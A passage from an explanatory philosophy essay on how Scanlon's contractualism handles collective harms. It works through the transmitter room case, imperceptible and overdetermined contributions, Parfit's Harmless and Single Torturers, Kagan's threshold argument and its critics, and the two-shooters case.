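# Contractualism and harms made of many tiny contributions

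## What contractualism asks, and why tiny contributions are a problem for it

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in a 1982 essay and worked out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its central idea is that people act wrongly when they could not justify their acts to everyone those acts affect. Its main rival is utilitarianism, which holds that people should do whatever produces the greatest total well-being. Utilitarians add up everybody's gains and losses, while contractualists look at each affected person separately.

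Because contractualism takes people one at a time, it has trouble with collective harms, which are serious harms that many acts produce together even though no single act seems to make a difference. Each act may hurt nobody noticeably, or it may make no difference because the other acts would have done the damage anyway. Polluted air is the usual example. The people who breathe it may be badly off, but if one of them asks a single driver for a justification, the driver can answer that this one journey did nothing to her that she could ever notice. That answer may well be true, and every other driver can give it too. It is therefore unclear whether a contractualist can explain why anyone has done wrong.

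### The formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* opens its account with Scanlon's 1998 formula, on which an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of general rules of conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. The rules are meant for people who want to reach an agreement that includes everyone, who know the relevant facts and whom nobody is forcing to agree. Scanlon now often says instead that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.

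Under contractualism, what matters is whether people could reasonably reject the way they are treated, not whether they actually agree to it. Scanlon, in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (October 2025), partly regrets the theory's name because it suggests an actual agreement. Suikkanen's short book *Contractualism* explains why actual agreement would be the wrong test. Some people are so modest that they do not object even when others treat them badly. If acceptance were enough, it would be fine to mistreat them, even though they could reasonably reject the treatment.

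In this theory, a principle is a general claim that a certain consideration is reason enough for anyone to act in a certain way under certain conditions. An example would be "Convenience is reason enough to drive into the city." Principles usually have gaps that people have to fill by judgement. The principle about promises, for instance, requires people to keep their word in normal conditions but leaves open how serious an emergency has to be before they may break it.

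To object to a principle, a person needs a personal reason, which means something that living under the principle would do to his or her own life. Pain, bodily injury and losing the ability to rely on other people's promises all count. The reason need not concern well-being. Someone whom a principle disadvantages because of race can object to the disrespect, even if a lottery would have imposed the same disadvantage. A person may not object that the act would wrong him or her, because that would be circular when the aim is to find out whether it would. One person's objection is called a complaint, and its strength depends on that person's personal reasons.

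Having a complaint against a principle is not enough to reject it reasonably. Suppose a principle burdens Smith, but every alternative burdens someone else more. If Smith is reasonable, he withdraws his objection when he sees that the other person's is more pressing. Suikkanen sets out the test as a procedure that compares a rule permitting some way of acting with a rule forbidding it. For each rule, we work out what lives people would come to live if everyone adopted it, and find the person it burdens most. We then compare those two people's complaints. The person with the stronger complaint can reasonably reject the rule that burdens her, and the other rule stands. If that rule forbids the act, the act is wrong.

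Scanlon thinks we should care about passing this test because it describes a good way of living with other people. We can tell a person who loses out that we took her objection as seriously as anyone else's, though she may still be unhappy. People owe this justification to *each* person, so it is not enough to justify an act to most of them or to the population as a whole.

### The technician and the football match

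Scanlon's best-known case shows what contractualists hoped to gain from their theory. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes it. Jones is stuck in the transmitter room of a television station, where electrical equipment has fallen on his arm. The equipment has crushed his hand and keeps giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, but a World Cup match is on, with an hour left and a great many people watching. Jones's injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Should they free him now, or leave him in pain for an hour until the match ends?

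Scanlon thinks they should free him now, and many people agree. A utilitarian would first add up the losses on each side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hour of pain lowers Jones's well-being by 1,000 units, and that missing fifteen minutes of football lowers each viewer's by a hundredth of a unit. If 50,000 people are watching, they would lose 500 units in total, and the rescuers should turn the transmitter off. If fifty million are watching, they would lose 500,000 units, and the rescuers should leave Jones where he is.

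Contractualists reply that the loss of 500,000 units is divided among fifty million people. Each loses only a hundredth of a unit, and none has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

This reply follows from two rules that the British philosopher Derek Parfit names in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. One is the individualist restriction, under which a person who rejects a principle may appeal only to what it would do to her or to any other single person, never to a sum across people. A viewer may complain about losing a quarter of an hour herself, but she may not add in the time everyone else would lose.

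The other rule, the impersonalist restriction, bars people from rejecting a principle because of the goodness or badness of outcomes as such. Without it, the viewer could get around the first rule by arguing that the world would be worse with so much enjoyment missing, and that this is a reason to leave the transmitter on even if it is not a reason of hers in particular. Scanlon accepts that outcomes can be good or bad in this way. He thinks that the pain of animals, for example, gives people reason to prevent it. But he assigns such reasons to a different part of morality from what people owe to each other.

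The second rule makes the theory person-affecting, meaning that an effect can ground a complaint only if it bears on some particular person. Parfit thought this too restrictive. He imagined a community that selfishly picks an energy policy that is a little better for its own members but much worse for the quality of life a century later. The choice of policy also changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the people alive in a hundred years would never have existed under the better policy. Since their lives are still worth living, none of them can complain that the policy made them worse off. Parfit concluded that contractualists should let people object to such a policy simply because it makes things go much worse.

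In their simplest form, the two restrictions together leave pairwise comparison, which sets one person's complaint against the single strongest complaint on the other side. Jones's pain is compared with one viewer's loss of fifteen minutes of viewing, so Jones has the stronger complaint however many viewers there are. Scanlon has always allowed some exceptions. In 1998 he let numbers break ties between equal burdens, and he has since given up what he calls the "strictly bilateral" reading, though he still insists that a ground for rejection must belong to a single person.

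The case is less clear than it looks. Bertram doubted, mostly as a joke about football, that it matches what people believe. One of his readers, signing as Ben, raised a stronger objection, that the rescuers would be saving Jones from a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit. If preventing harms matters more than providing benefits, that partly explains why people side with Jones, without assuming a ban on adding people's claims together.

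Parfit attacked the ban on aggregation. Suppose Jack and a million other people will all die at 30. Doctors can either give Jack forty more years, or give Jack and all the others five more years each. Strict pairwise comparison favours giving Jack the forty years, and Parfit called that answer clearly false. He thought utilitarians are wrong to ignore how burdens are distributed between people, but right to count how many people are affected. Jack's case is hard to dismiss, but it does not show that fifty million viewers should outweigh Jones, and Parfit did not think they should.

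### Complaints too small to press

Tiny losses become a problem for contractualism when they fall on the victims rather than, as in the transmitter room case, on the people who ought to give way.

Imagine a thousand households each run a pump at night to keep their cellars dry. Each pump raises the noise in Ana's bedroom by an amount she cannot hear, but together the pumps keep her awake until morning. Each household's pumping is an imperceptible contribution, meaning an act whose own effect no victim can notice, though many such acts together do serious harm. Ana goes to one household and objects. If that household alone stopped pumping, its cellar would be wet, and she would not be able to tell the difference.

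Philosophers disagree about whether a person's discomfort can get worse by an amount she could not possibly notice. If it can, Ana has a minute complaint against the household, and if it can't, she has none. Parfit (1984) took the view that it can in *Reasons and Persons*, where he also devised the most famous case of this kind, about torturers who each add an unnoticeable amount to their victims' pain.

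Suppose a footbridge will collapse under the weight of twenty people. Twenty-five people step onto it at the same moment, and it falls on a boatman underneath and breaks his leg. This is an overdetermined harm, one that would still have happened if any one of the contributing acts had been left out. The injury is serious, and the boatman certainly notices it. But if any one of the twenty-five had stayed off the bridge, the other twenty-four would still have broken his leg. If a complaint against an act must rest on the difference the act made to the person complaining, the boatman has no complaint against any of them. Each of them, however, can point out that walking round by the next bridge would have taken ten minutes.

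So a pairwise comparison of single acts always favors the pump owner over each household and the walker over each person on the bridge, even though Ana lies awake and the boatman goes to hospital.

### Where the small effects land

In Ana's case, all the tiny effects fall on her, which isn't true of every case of tiny effects. Whether small effects fall on one person or are spread over many matters a great deal to a contractualist, and an example with money makes the difference easy to see. Suppose an act earns 5 cents for whoever does it. In the first version, each of 100,000 people does the act once, and each act takes 1 cent from Ana and nothing from anyone else.

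| Effects that converge on one person | People who lose | Largest loss to any one person | Total loss | Gain to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 act | 1 | 1 cent | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| 100,000 acts | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 5 cents |

In the second version, each act takes 1 cent from each of 100,000 people, and no two acts touch the same people.

| Effects that spread over many people | People who lose | Largest loss to any one person | Total loss | Gain to each agent |
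|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 act | 100,000 | 1 cent | $1,000 | 5 cents |
| 10 acts | 1,000,000 | 1 cent | $10,000 | 5 cents |

The total loss is $1,000 in the bottom row of the first table and in the top row of the second. A utilitarian who cares only about totals treats those losses as equal, but a contractualist does not. The individualist restriction allows intrapersonal aggregation, which means adding up the many small effects that fall on one person, so Ana can complain about the whole $1,000 she loses in the first table. It rules out interpersonal aggregation, which means adding up effects that fall on different people. In the second table nobody loses more than a cent, so nobody has a complaint bigger than a cent, and the agent who would have to forgo 5 cents has a stronger one.

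That second result is awkward. The agent destroys $1,000 of other people's money to make 5 cents, and pairwise comparison favors the agent by the same reasoning that justified rescuing Jones from the transmitter room. A contractualist who wants to accept the verdict about Jones but reject this one has to find a relevant difference between the football viewers and people who each lose a cent.

Real cases often combine the two patterns. If 100,000 people each do an act that takes a cent from each of the *same* 100,000 people, each victim loses $1,000. Pollution works like this. One car's exhaust spreads thinly over a whole city, and the exhaust of all the cars reaches each resident. Parfit remarks that small effects of this sort add up. Scanlon agrees, and replies that at least part of what adds up is the cumulative effect of many people's acts on each individual.

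### One act, or a principle for everyone

Ana's $1,000 appears only if someone counts all the acts. Whether contractualists may count them all depends on what they are testing.

We can apply the contractualist test to a single act or to a principle for everyone. If we test a single act, Ana's complaint is worth 1 cent and the agent's is worth 5 cents, so the act is permissible, and the same is true for each of the hundred thousand agents. If we test a principle such as "anyone may do this in order to gain 5 cents", Ana would lose $1,000 under the principle, while each agent would lose 5 cents under a ban. Ana can therefore reasonably reject the principle, which makes each agent's act wrong.

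Suikkanen gives an example with the same structure. A certain way of treating people mildly amuses those who do it and does trivial harm on any one occasion, but it seriously harms people who are repeatedly subjected to it. He compares a rule permitting this treatment with a rule forbidding it. The repeated victims have a serious objection to the permitting rule, while nobody loses more than a minor amusement under the forbidding rule.

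Scanlon's formula tests principles rather than individual acts, and he gives three reasons for this. The first, which helps Ana, is that small effects on a victim can add up. The second is that small burdens on the people who have to comply can add up too. Pulling a child out of a pond burdens a passer-by very little, but a duty to do it burdens someone more if they walk every day past a pond where children play unsupervised. The third is that people want assurance as well as good treatment. For instance, they have reason to want justified confidence that others will not come into their homes, and adding up particular intrusions does not capture the value of that confidence. Other philosophers, including Hanoch Sheinman, have defended a contractualism that tests acts directly.

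Testing principles gives Ana grounds to object, but it helps the people in the second table less. A principle that lets anyone take a cent from each of 100,000 strangers still costs each stranger only a cent, unless people take from the same strangers often enough to matter. How often that will happen is a question of fact, and the answer can change as more people take up the practice.

The walker on the footbridge can also propose a narrower principle than "people may step on to overloaded bridges". She can say that people may step on to a bridge when they know that it will fall whether they do or not. Parfit noticed a similar escape from the question "What if everyone did that?" Someone who believes that his contribution to a common effort would make no difference can will that everyone in his position hold back, because he is only willing that people skip contributions that would achieve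 nothing. The walker reasons in the same way about doing something harmful, rather than about failing to do something helpful. Her principle seems to leave the boatman no worse off than a ban on such steps would, since it applies only when his leg is going to break anyway, so it is not obvious what personal reason he could have for rejecting it.

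## The Harmless Torturers: pain added in steps no one can feel

Derek Parfit's best-known case has much the same structure as the case of Ana and the households whose pumps keep her awake. But Parfit's torturers have a thousand victims instead of one and, unlike the households, have no decent reason for what they do.

Parfit (1984) tells the story in two stages in *Reasons and Persons*. In the first, the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any single turn, but after the thousandth she is in severe pain.

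Then the torturers change their method. Each now presses a button once, which turns the switch on all thousand instruments by one step. When everybody has pressed, every instrument has gone up by a thousand steps and the victims suffer as much as before. But no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers, and he thinks each acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days.

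It is hard to disagree, since rewiring a machine doesn't make a torturer innocent. But what does each torturer do wrong, and which victim could complain about it?

Parfit calls an effect imperceptible only if the person affected could never notice it. This excludes a secret dose of radiation that causes you to die of cancer years later, because you will notice the harm even if you never learn its cause. Real disasters may also have imperceptible effects. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, pointed to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal toxic leak, which killed and sickened people and also did many others a slight, painless harm that they allegedly could not perceive.

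### What one torturer adds

Let H be the extra pain each victim suffers on top of the mild pain she woke up with. If all the steps are equal, each Harmless Torturer adds H/1000 to each victim's pain.

| | Victims affected | Pain added to each | Sum across victims | Strongest single complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One torturer, Bad Old Days | 1 | H | H | H |
| One Harmless Torturer | 1,000 | H/1000 | H | H/1000 |
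| All the Harmless Torturers | 1,000 | H | 1,000 × H | H |

Parfit's simplest explanation of the wrong is that a Harmless Torturer causes as much total suffering as he did before, but spreads it across more people. Contractualists cannot use this explanation, because the individualist restriction forbids adding up harms to different people. Each victim can complain of at most H/1000 from any one torturer.

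Whether that is enough depends on what the torturer gets for pressing. If he gets nothing, even a minute complaint is stronger than his, and a contractualist who tests acts one at a time can condemn him. But suppose the prison gives everyone who presses a cup of coffee, which matters more to a tired man than H/1000 matters to a victim. Pairwise comparison then favors him and each of his colleagues, so a ban on torture that rests on this test gives victims little protection, because a very small benefit to each torturer can overturn it.

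### Does a single step hurt at all?

The victim has even a complaint of H/1000 only if the step makes her pain worse. Many people doubt that it does, because they don't see in what sense she could be in more pain if she feels no difference.

Parfit has an argument about this, which he sets out for thirsty men receiving water by the drop. It carries over to the torturers. Take two claims that both look right:

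- Pain cannot get worse by an amount that the sufferer could not possibly notice.
- If one pain is no worse than a second, and the second is no worse than a third, then the first is no worse than the third.

The pain after one step of the switch is no worse than it was at the start, because the victim cannot notice the change. The pain after two steps is no worse than after one, and so, by the second claim, no worse than at the start. The same reasoning, repeated for the other 998 steps, implies that severe pain is no worse than mild pain. That is absurd, so one of the claims must be false.

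Parfit gives up the claim about noticing. He thinks a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop. People make small mistakes when they report other experiences, and he sees no reason why they could not also be slightly wrong about how much they mind a pain.

Someone who keeps the claim that pain cannot worsen unnoticed must give up the other claim and accept that a thousand steps can make a pain much worse although no single step does. On that view, one torturer adds nothing to anybody's suffering, and if he acts wrongly, it is only because his act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Parfit thought the choice between the claims made little practical difference, since the torturers act wrongly either way. But it matters to a contractualist who tests single acts, as it did in Ana's case. If a single press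 adds nothing to anyone's suffering, the torturer can justify it even without the coffee.

### Kagan's argument that some step must be felt

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) shares the doubts about imperceptible pain. He thinks pain is bad because of how it feels, and he isn't sure it makes sense to say that a pain has grown without feeling any different. But he denies that a case like the Harmless Torturers is possible.

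His version has a single victim, who begins in no pain, and a thousand people who each have one switch. Suppose the victim is asked "Are you in pain?" at every setting, from no switches on to all 1,000. At setting 0, she answers no. If every setting feels exactly like the one before it, she must give the same answer each time, even at setting 1,000, where she is in agony. She plainly would not, so at least one switch must change how she feels.

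Kagan thinks the victim might start to hesitate rather than jump from a firm no to a firm yes. If we could ask her a hundred times at each setting, she might report mild discomfort eleven times instead of ten. He thinks people easily overlook such small changes, especially when they compare only two neighboring settings. A victim who cannot tell setting 66 from setting 67 might still find that 66 feels like setting 0 and 67 doesn't.

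So some of the switches hurt, and nobody knows which. Kagan therefore treats pressing a switch as taking a risk and calculates the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and if she does, 25 more chickens suffer. The expected harm of buying one chicken is therefore one chicken's suffering, although most purchases change nothing.

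The torturers' arithmetic is similar. Suppose a victim can feel 200 of the thousand steps, and each of those adds H/200 to her pain. A torturer who does not know which steps they are has a one in five chance of making her feel worse, so the expected harm to her is a fifth of H/200, or H/1000. In general, if *n* acts together do harm *B*, each has an expected harm of *B/n*. Kagan compares this with each act's share of whatever good the acts do, *g/n*. Since the total harm is greater than the total good, each act is bad on balance. With a thousand victims, the expected harm of one press is H. Kagan thus reaches the same total as Parfit without assuming that there are pains nobody feels.

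The argument works only if the torturers don't know whether their own acts will make a difference. Kagan imagines a shopper who learns from a reliable source that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and will sell exactly 66 chickens to other people today. The shopper's chicken would be the 67th, so buying it would not trigger a new order. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results) then has no objection to the purchase.

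A call like that to the torturers would be more disturbing. Suppose all thousand press their buttons every day, and a technician who has studied the victims tells them that nobody feels the difference between 999 presses and 1,000. Each torturer can correctly say that his victims would feel the same if he stayed at home. On Kagan's account, none of them causes any expected harm, yet together they still put a thousand people in agony.

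In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argued against relying on expected consequences in cases like these. In one of his examples, which Hedden discusses at length in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, a man called Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One extra customer has practically no chance of changing how many he prints. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero, even though the shirts are made because people buy them.

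Hedden replies that the example works because Budolfson supplies the figures. Spare stock in a supply chain moves the thresholds further apart, which makes any one purchase less likely to cross a threshold but makes the effect bigger if it does. Real shoppers have little idea where the thresholds are, so for them the two changes roughly cancel out. That seems a fair answer about chickens, but torturers who run the same machines on the same people every day might know more about where the thresholds are.

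### The objection from vagueness

The philosopher Julia Nefsky attacked an earlier step in Kagan's argument, in a reply published the same year. Hedden reports her charge that Kagan simply dismisses the sorites paradox, the old puzzle about heaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to vague words, which have no clear boundaries. Adding a single grain of wheat never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into a heap. One grain is not a heap, so two grains are not, so three are not, and by the same reasoning no amount of wheat makes a heap. The reasoning must go wrong somewhere, but few people would conclude that there must be one particular grain that makes the difference.

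"In pain" is also vague, and a person who has to keep answering a vague question will change her answer somewhere. Kagan's victim says she is not in pain at one end of the dial and says she is at the other, and he infers that some step in between must have changed how she felt. But perhaps the point where her answer changes shows more about how she uses the phrase than about any change in the feeling.

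Kagan anticipated some of this. He points out in a footnote that the heap puzzle requires only that no single grain turns a non-heap into a heap, and that a grain might still make a perceptible difference. A victim who begins to hesitate may have noticed something, even if nobody would say that her pain began then. He also considers the objection that if the victim's answers differ between two settings, we can infer that the settings differ, but not that she can feel the difference. He replies that she is reporting, immediately and spontaneously, how each setting feels, so a difference in her reports is a difference in the feeling. That is plausible when her answers clearly change, but less convincing when she goes from ten reports of discomfort in a hundred to eleven.

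Other philosophers have tried to keep Kagan's conclusion without relying on what the victim says. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post written in answer to Nefsky, argues that saying no contribution makes a difference misdescribes these cases. Either many contributions each make a very small difference, or a few trigger large differences, and the expected harm is about the same either way.

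Hedden argues from the meaning of "exactly as painful as". If a first pain is exactly as painful as a second, and the second exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. A chain of a thousand exact matches therefore cannot lead from no pain to agony, so at least one setting must differ from its neighbor, though the difference may be slight and the victim may be unable to tell. The same thermometer reading for two things doesn't show that they are exactly as hot as each other, and Hedden thinks a person's failure to tell two pains apart likewise doesn't show that they are exactly as painful. He does not solve the heap puzzle and says he doesn't need to, because what matters morally is how painful a setting is, and we can ask that without deciding whether the word "painful" applies. He even allows that there may be no fact about which neighbors differ, as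 long as it is a fact that some do.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, gives a different argument for a threshold, which is that the best theories of vagueness imply one. According to supervaluationism, for example, a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a statement containing it is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose any step from 150 to 300 is an acceptable place to say that pain begins. Wherever we draw the line, some step is the first one past it. So it is true that some step takes the victim into pain, although it isn't true of any particular step that it is the one. Gunnemyr reaches the same conclusion from three-valued logic and from the epistemic view, on which vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. He thinks Nefsky exposed serious faults in Kagan's argument but didn't show that its conclusion was false.

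This rescue creates a problem, because a threshold of the kind Gunnemyr describes need not be perceptible. If only felt differences matter, as Kagan assumed, a torturer might push a victim across it and do her no harm that counts. Gunnemyr considers two ways of repairing the argument and accepts neither. The first rests on the controversial assumption that if a victim cannot perceive any difference between settings 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, she cannot perceive any between 1 and 3. The second relies on comparing two neighboring settings with some third setting, as in the example of 66 and 67, and he doubts that this is always possible.

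Kagan seems to be right that at least some of the steps must make the pain worse. His claim that the victim can feel those steps is much harder to establish, and anyone who drops that claim more or less accepts Parfit's view that pain can get worse without the victim noticing.

### What a victim gains if Kagan is right

Suppose, though, that Kagan is right. Each victim can feel 200 of the steps, and each torturer risks causing one of them, so each torturer does H of expected harm across the thousand victims. What complaint can one victim then make against one torturer?

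She can complain about the risk he imposed on her, which is worth H/1000. If she did feel his press, she can complain about a loss of H/200. If the steps that people can feel lie in different places for different victims, about 200 of them will feel his press on a typical day, and their losses will again add up to H. But no victim loses more than H/200 because of him, and his coffee may still be worth more than that to him. Kagan was defending consequentialists, who may add up harms across people, and his success does almost nothing to help a contractualist who tests single acts.

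A related question about self-defense adds to this difficulty. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* considers whether people could be justified in killing someone who would otherwise inflict a tiny harm on each of a great many victims, and suggests that in some cases such a person does seem liable to be killed. If that is right, it is very hard to explain by comparing complaints about a single act one pair at a time, because no victim's complaint of H/1000 could outweigh the torturer's complaint against being killed.

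### From the button to the principle

Contractualists do much better when they test a principle, such as "Anyone may press the button to get a cup of coffee." If people generally accept this principle and act on it, each victim receives all thousand steps, and her complaint against it is H. Under a principle that forbids pressing, each torturer goes without a coffee. The victim can therefore reasonably reject the permission. Any principle that lets people press for reasons this slight has the same result, so all thousand presses are wrong.

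The move from H/1000 to H is intrapersonal aggregation, like adding up Ana's cents, because all thousand steps happen to the same person. Scanlon has recently added that most wrongs of this kind depend on people having already established a norm against the acts, which is an easy condition to meet for torture.

This answer makes most of the dispute about thresholds unnecessary. Whether every step adds a little pain, or a fifth of them add more and the rest add nothing, the victim ends the day in severe pain. She can easily tell that life from the one she would have had if nobody had been allowed to press.

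The contractualist answer also works however many victims there are. In Kagan's version there is only one, so each torturer does H/1000 of harm in total, where Parfit's torturer did H. An explanation that relies on each torturer's total is therefore a thousand times weaker, but the victim's complaint against the principle is still H. Suppose instead that a million torturers each add a millionth of H to the one victim and get a coffee for it. It's quite possible that a million coffees contain more enjoyment than one person's agony contains suffering. If so, Kagan's arithmetic no longer implies that anyone acts wrongly. The contractualist still compares H with one coffee, so pressing the button is still wrong.

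The 999 further victims are not part of what makes the act wrong, which may seem odd. A contractualist can reply that torturing more people is a greater wrong only in the sense that it wrongs more people, which is what Scanlon says about failing to save a larger group.

Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, doubts that people who reject consequentialism can avoid the problem so easily. She examines attempts to condemn a torturer because he takes part in what a group does, or because it would be unfair of him not to do his share in preventing the harm. She argues that all of them leave it unclear how the group's effect gives *him* a reason to stop if his own button press cannot play any significant part in causing the pain.

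One account she discusses is that of the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that people are accountable for what they do together. He imagines two friends having a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket on a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The friend with the drinks may owe the gardener an apology, because it was their picnic, but he did nothing wrong. Could a Harmless Torturer claim to be connected to the pain in the same way?

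Nefsky herself answers that he could at least have expected the harm, unlike the friend with the drinks. She still isn't sure that this makes his act wrong if the act changes nothing. A similar doubt applies to the contractualist answer. The victim rejects the permission because of her agony, but she would still be in agony if only this torturer obeyed the ban.

The best reply is that contractualists ask what could count as a sufficient reason for pressing, not what one torturer would achieve by stopping. A reason that is sufficient for him is sufficient for anyone in the same position. If he may press to get a coffee, so may the other 999, who like coffee just as much. This reply is convincing as long as the torturers are in the same position, so a torturer who wants to escape it will look for a difference between his position and the others'.

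### The Single Torturer

Parfit describes a case in which only one torturer turns up for work one morning. Through natural causes, each victim is already in fairly severe pain, about as bad as it would be after 500 turns of the switch. The torturer knows this and presses the button, with the same effect as the 501st turn on an ordinary day. He knows that he is making nobody's pain perceptibly worse. He also knows that no one else is adding to the pain, so he doesn't belong to a group that together makes it worse.

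Parfit was inclined to think the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. Their opinion matters because the Single Torturer presses the button with the same effects as on any other day. People who excuse him cannot condemn each Harmless Torturer for the total pain he inflicts, since the Single Torturer inflicts the same total. In 1984 Parfit therefore recommended an explanation that appeals to what the torturers do together, which he thought would be less controversial.

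Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft he never finished, he says of the mistake he had attributed to others, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He had come to think that we never need to appeal to what groups do, and that the effects of single acts are enough.

The draft contains an improved version of the Single Torturer. Because we may be inclined to condemn a torturer for his profession, Parfit replaced him with his innocent nephew, who is offered a turn on the machines while everyone else is on holiday. The nephew finds them half primed, as they would be on a working day after half the torturers had pressed their buttons. His uncle says that lightning caused a short circuit. If that is true, the nephew is acting alone, but if the uncle is lying, the nephew is acting with other people. The effect on the victims is the same either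 way, and Parfit could not see how the moral objection could differ. He concluded that the nephew acts wrongly even if the story about the lightning is true.

A contractualist has a reason to think it matters whether lightning or other torturers caused the first 500 steps, because only people can live by principles. If other torturers caused them, a general ban on pressing would spare the victims those steps as well as the nephew's, but if lightning did, the ban would spare them only the nephew's.

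But this means the victims have lost their strong complaint. The nephew can propose a principle that people may press when nobody else is pressing. However many people accept it, no victim ever gets more than one step of pain a day from other people. Her complaint against the nephew's amusement is then only H/1000, as it was when we were testing single acts.

Suppose somebody pressed the button once a day for a thousand days. Each victim would get as many steps as the Harmless Torturers give her in a single day. If Parfit is right about unnoticed pain, the extra suffering might even come to the same total. But the machines reset every morning, so she never gets a second step on the same day and never feels any of the pain. It is hard to believe that she has as much reason to object to this as to a day of agony. Scanlon himself says that the strength of a reason does not always follow from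 the amount of pain or length of life involved.

Scanlon's move away from strict pairwise comparison might offer more. On his newer account, equivalent reasons on the two sides can counterbalance each other, and whoever has a reason left over can reasonably reject the principle. Suppose that the tiny complaints of ten victims are together equivalent to the nephew's wish to try the machine. Those ten complaints counterbalance it, and nothing opposes the complaint of any of the other 990 victims. If this is a fair use of Scanlon's argument, the nephew acts wrongly. But it may not be, because Scanlon works the argument out for equal stakes, such as one life against another, and says that extending it to unequal stakes would require equivalences that he does not supply. He also insists that many people's lesser reasons never combine into a ground for rejecting a principle, though they can affect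 how burdensome rejecting it would be.

### A torturer whom no one will join

We can make the case harder by removing the lightning and the natural causes. The machines are at zero, and the other 999 torturers have resigned. One man presses the button once. Each victim's mild pain rises by a step she cannot feel, and nobody will ever add another.

Contractualists are supposed to judge a principle by what living under it would be like. That makes it hard to condemn the lone torturer by saying that "Anyone may press" would be a terrible principle if everyone acted on it, because not everyone would. Scanlon gives an example of how everyone accepting a principle differs from everyone acting on it. If everybody drove through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning, there would be chaos. Yet nothing bad happens if everybody accepts that convenience is a good enough reason to do it,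 because hardly anyone wants to. The lone torturer can say that hardly anyone wants to press, either.

A better objection to him is that people wired to these machines have reason to want assurance that nobody will press. If a principle lets people press whenever they believe they are alone, the victims' safety depends on whether those beliefs are correct.

Mistakes can do a surprising amount of harm. Suppose that on 99 days out of 100 exactly one person presses, and that on the remaining day all thousand people with access to the button press it, each wrongly believing that they are the only one. A victim's expected harm per day is then 0.99 × H/1000 + 0.01 × H, which is about eleven times H/1000, and nearly all of it comes from the day when everyone presses. She also has to live with not knowing which day that will be, whereas each would-be presser who refrains gives up a moment's amusement.

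So a contractualist can object to the lone torturer in any world, including ours, where people misjudge what others will do. Scanlon reasons similarly about promises. Breaking a particular promise might do more good than harm, but he thinks people could reasonably reject a principle that let others break their word whenever a third party would gain slightly more, because promises would then be worthless as assurances.

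Parfit's torturer, however, knows that he is alone rather than merely believing it. If a lock let only one person press the button, and the victims knew about it, they would have all the assurance they could want, and their complaint would shrink to H/1000 again. A contractualist would then have to say that this man does his victims at most a very slight wrong, and that his character is mainly what bothers us. We suspect that someone who enjoys pressing that button would have liked the Bad Old Days. Parfit separates what a person does from how much he deserves blame, and remarks that some new recruits among the Harmless Torturers might have refused orders under the old regime, because inflicting severe pain on one person takes more brutality.

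This conclusion isn't absurd, since many of the people Parfit knew thought the Single Torturer did nothing wrong. But it does mean that a man's press can be seriously wrong on Monday, when the whole staff is in, and nearly harmless on Tuesday, when he does the same thing to the same victims but is the only one pressing. Parfit came to think that no sound theory could allow that. A contractualist can accept it, because on Monday the man needs a permission that would also let his colleagues press, and the victims have reason to refuse it because of the pain that all thousand steps would add.

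## Two shooters and one death: harm that would have happened anyway

Being killed is clearly a harm, while one step of the torturers' switch may not be. Yet a fatal bullet can also make no difference to the person it hits, as Parfit shows with three short cases in the same chapter as the torturers.

In the first, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot by itself would have killed him.

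| | Y shoots | Y holds his fire |
|---|---|---|
| X shoots | The man dies | The man dies |
| X holds his fire | The man dies | The man lives |

X and Y both shoot the man, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can therefore truthfully tell the widow that the other's bullet would have killed her husband anyway.

In the second case, X tricks the man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within a few minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. Y shortens his life by a few minutes but spares him a painful death, so on balance Y hasn't made things worse for him. Neither has X, because Y would have killed the man even without the poison.

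"He would have died anyway" is a different excuse from "he could not feel it". If Parfit is right about unnoticed pain, each torturer adds H/1000 to a victim's suffering, and a thousand such amounts make H. The shooters' contributions do not add up this way. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, so the two differences sum to zero even though the man dies. A contractualist who tests single acts could at least begin with a tiny complaint against each torturer. The dead man, like the boatman under the footbridge, seems to have no complaint against any single act.

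Parfit argues against saying that each shooter did half the killing, because dividing up results like this leads to bad decisions. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped and four people can save them by standing on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five stand on the platform, each one's share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. By this reckoning, the fifth person should join them, and ten people die even though the other four could have saved the miners without help. Parfit concludes that we should measure what an act does by what would have happened without it. By that measure, neither X nor Y harms the man they shoot, so anyone who thinks that only the effects of single acts matter has to conclude that neither acts wrongly.

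### The smallest group

Parfit answered in 1984 that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y together harm the man, since he would have lived if both had acted differently.

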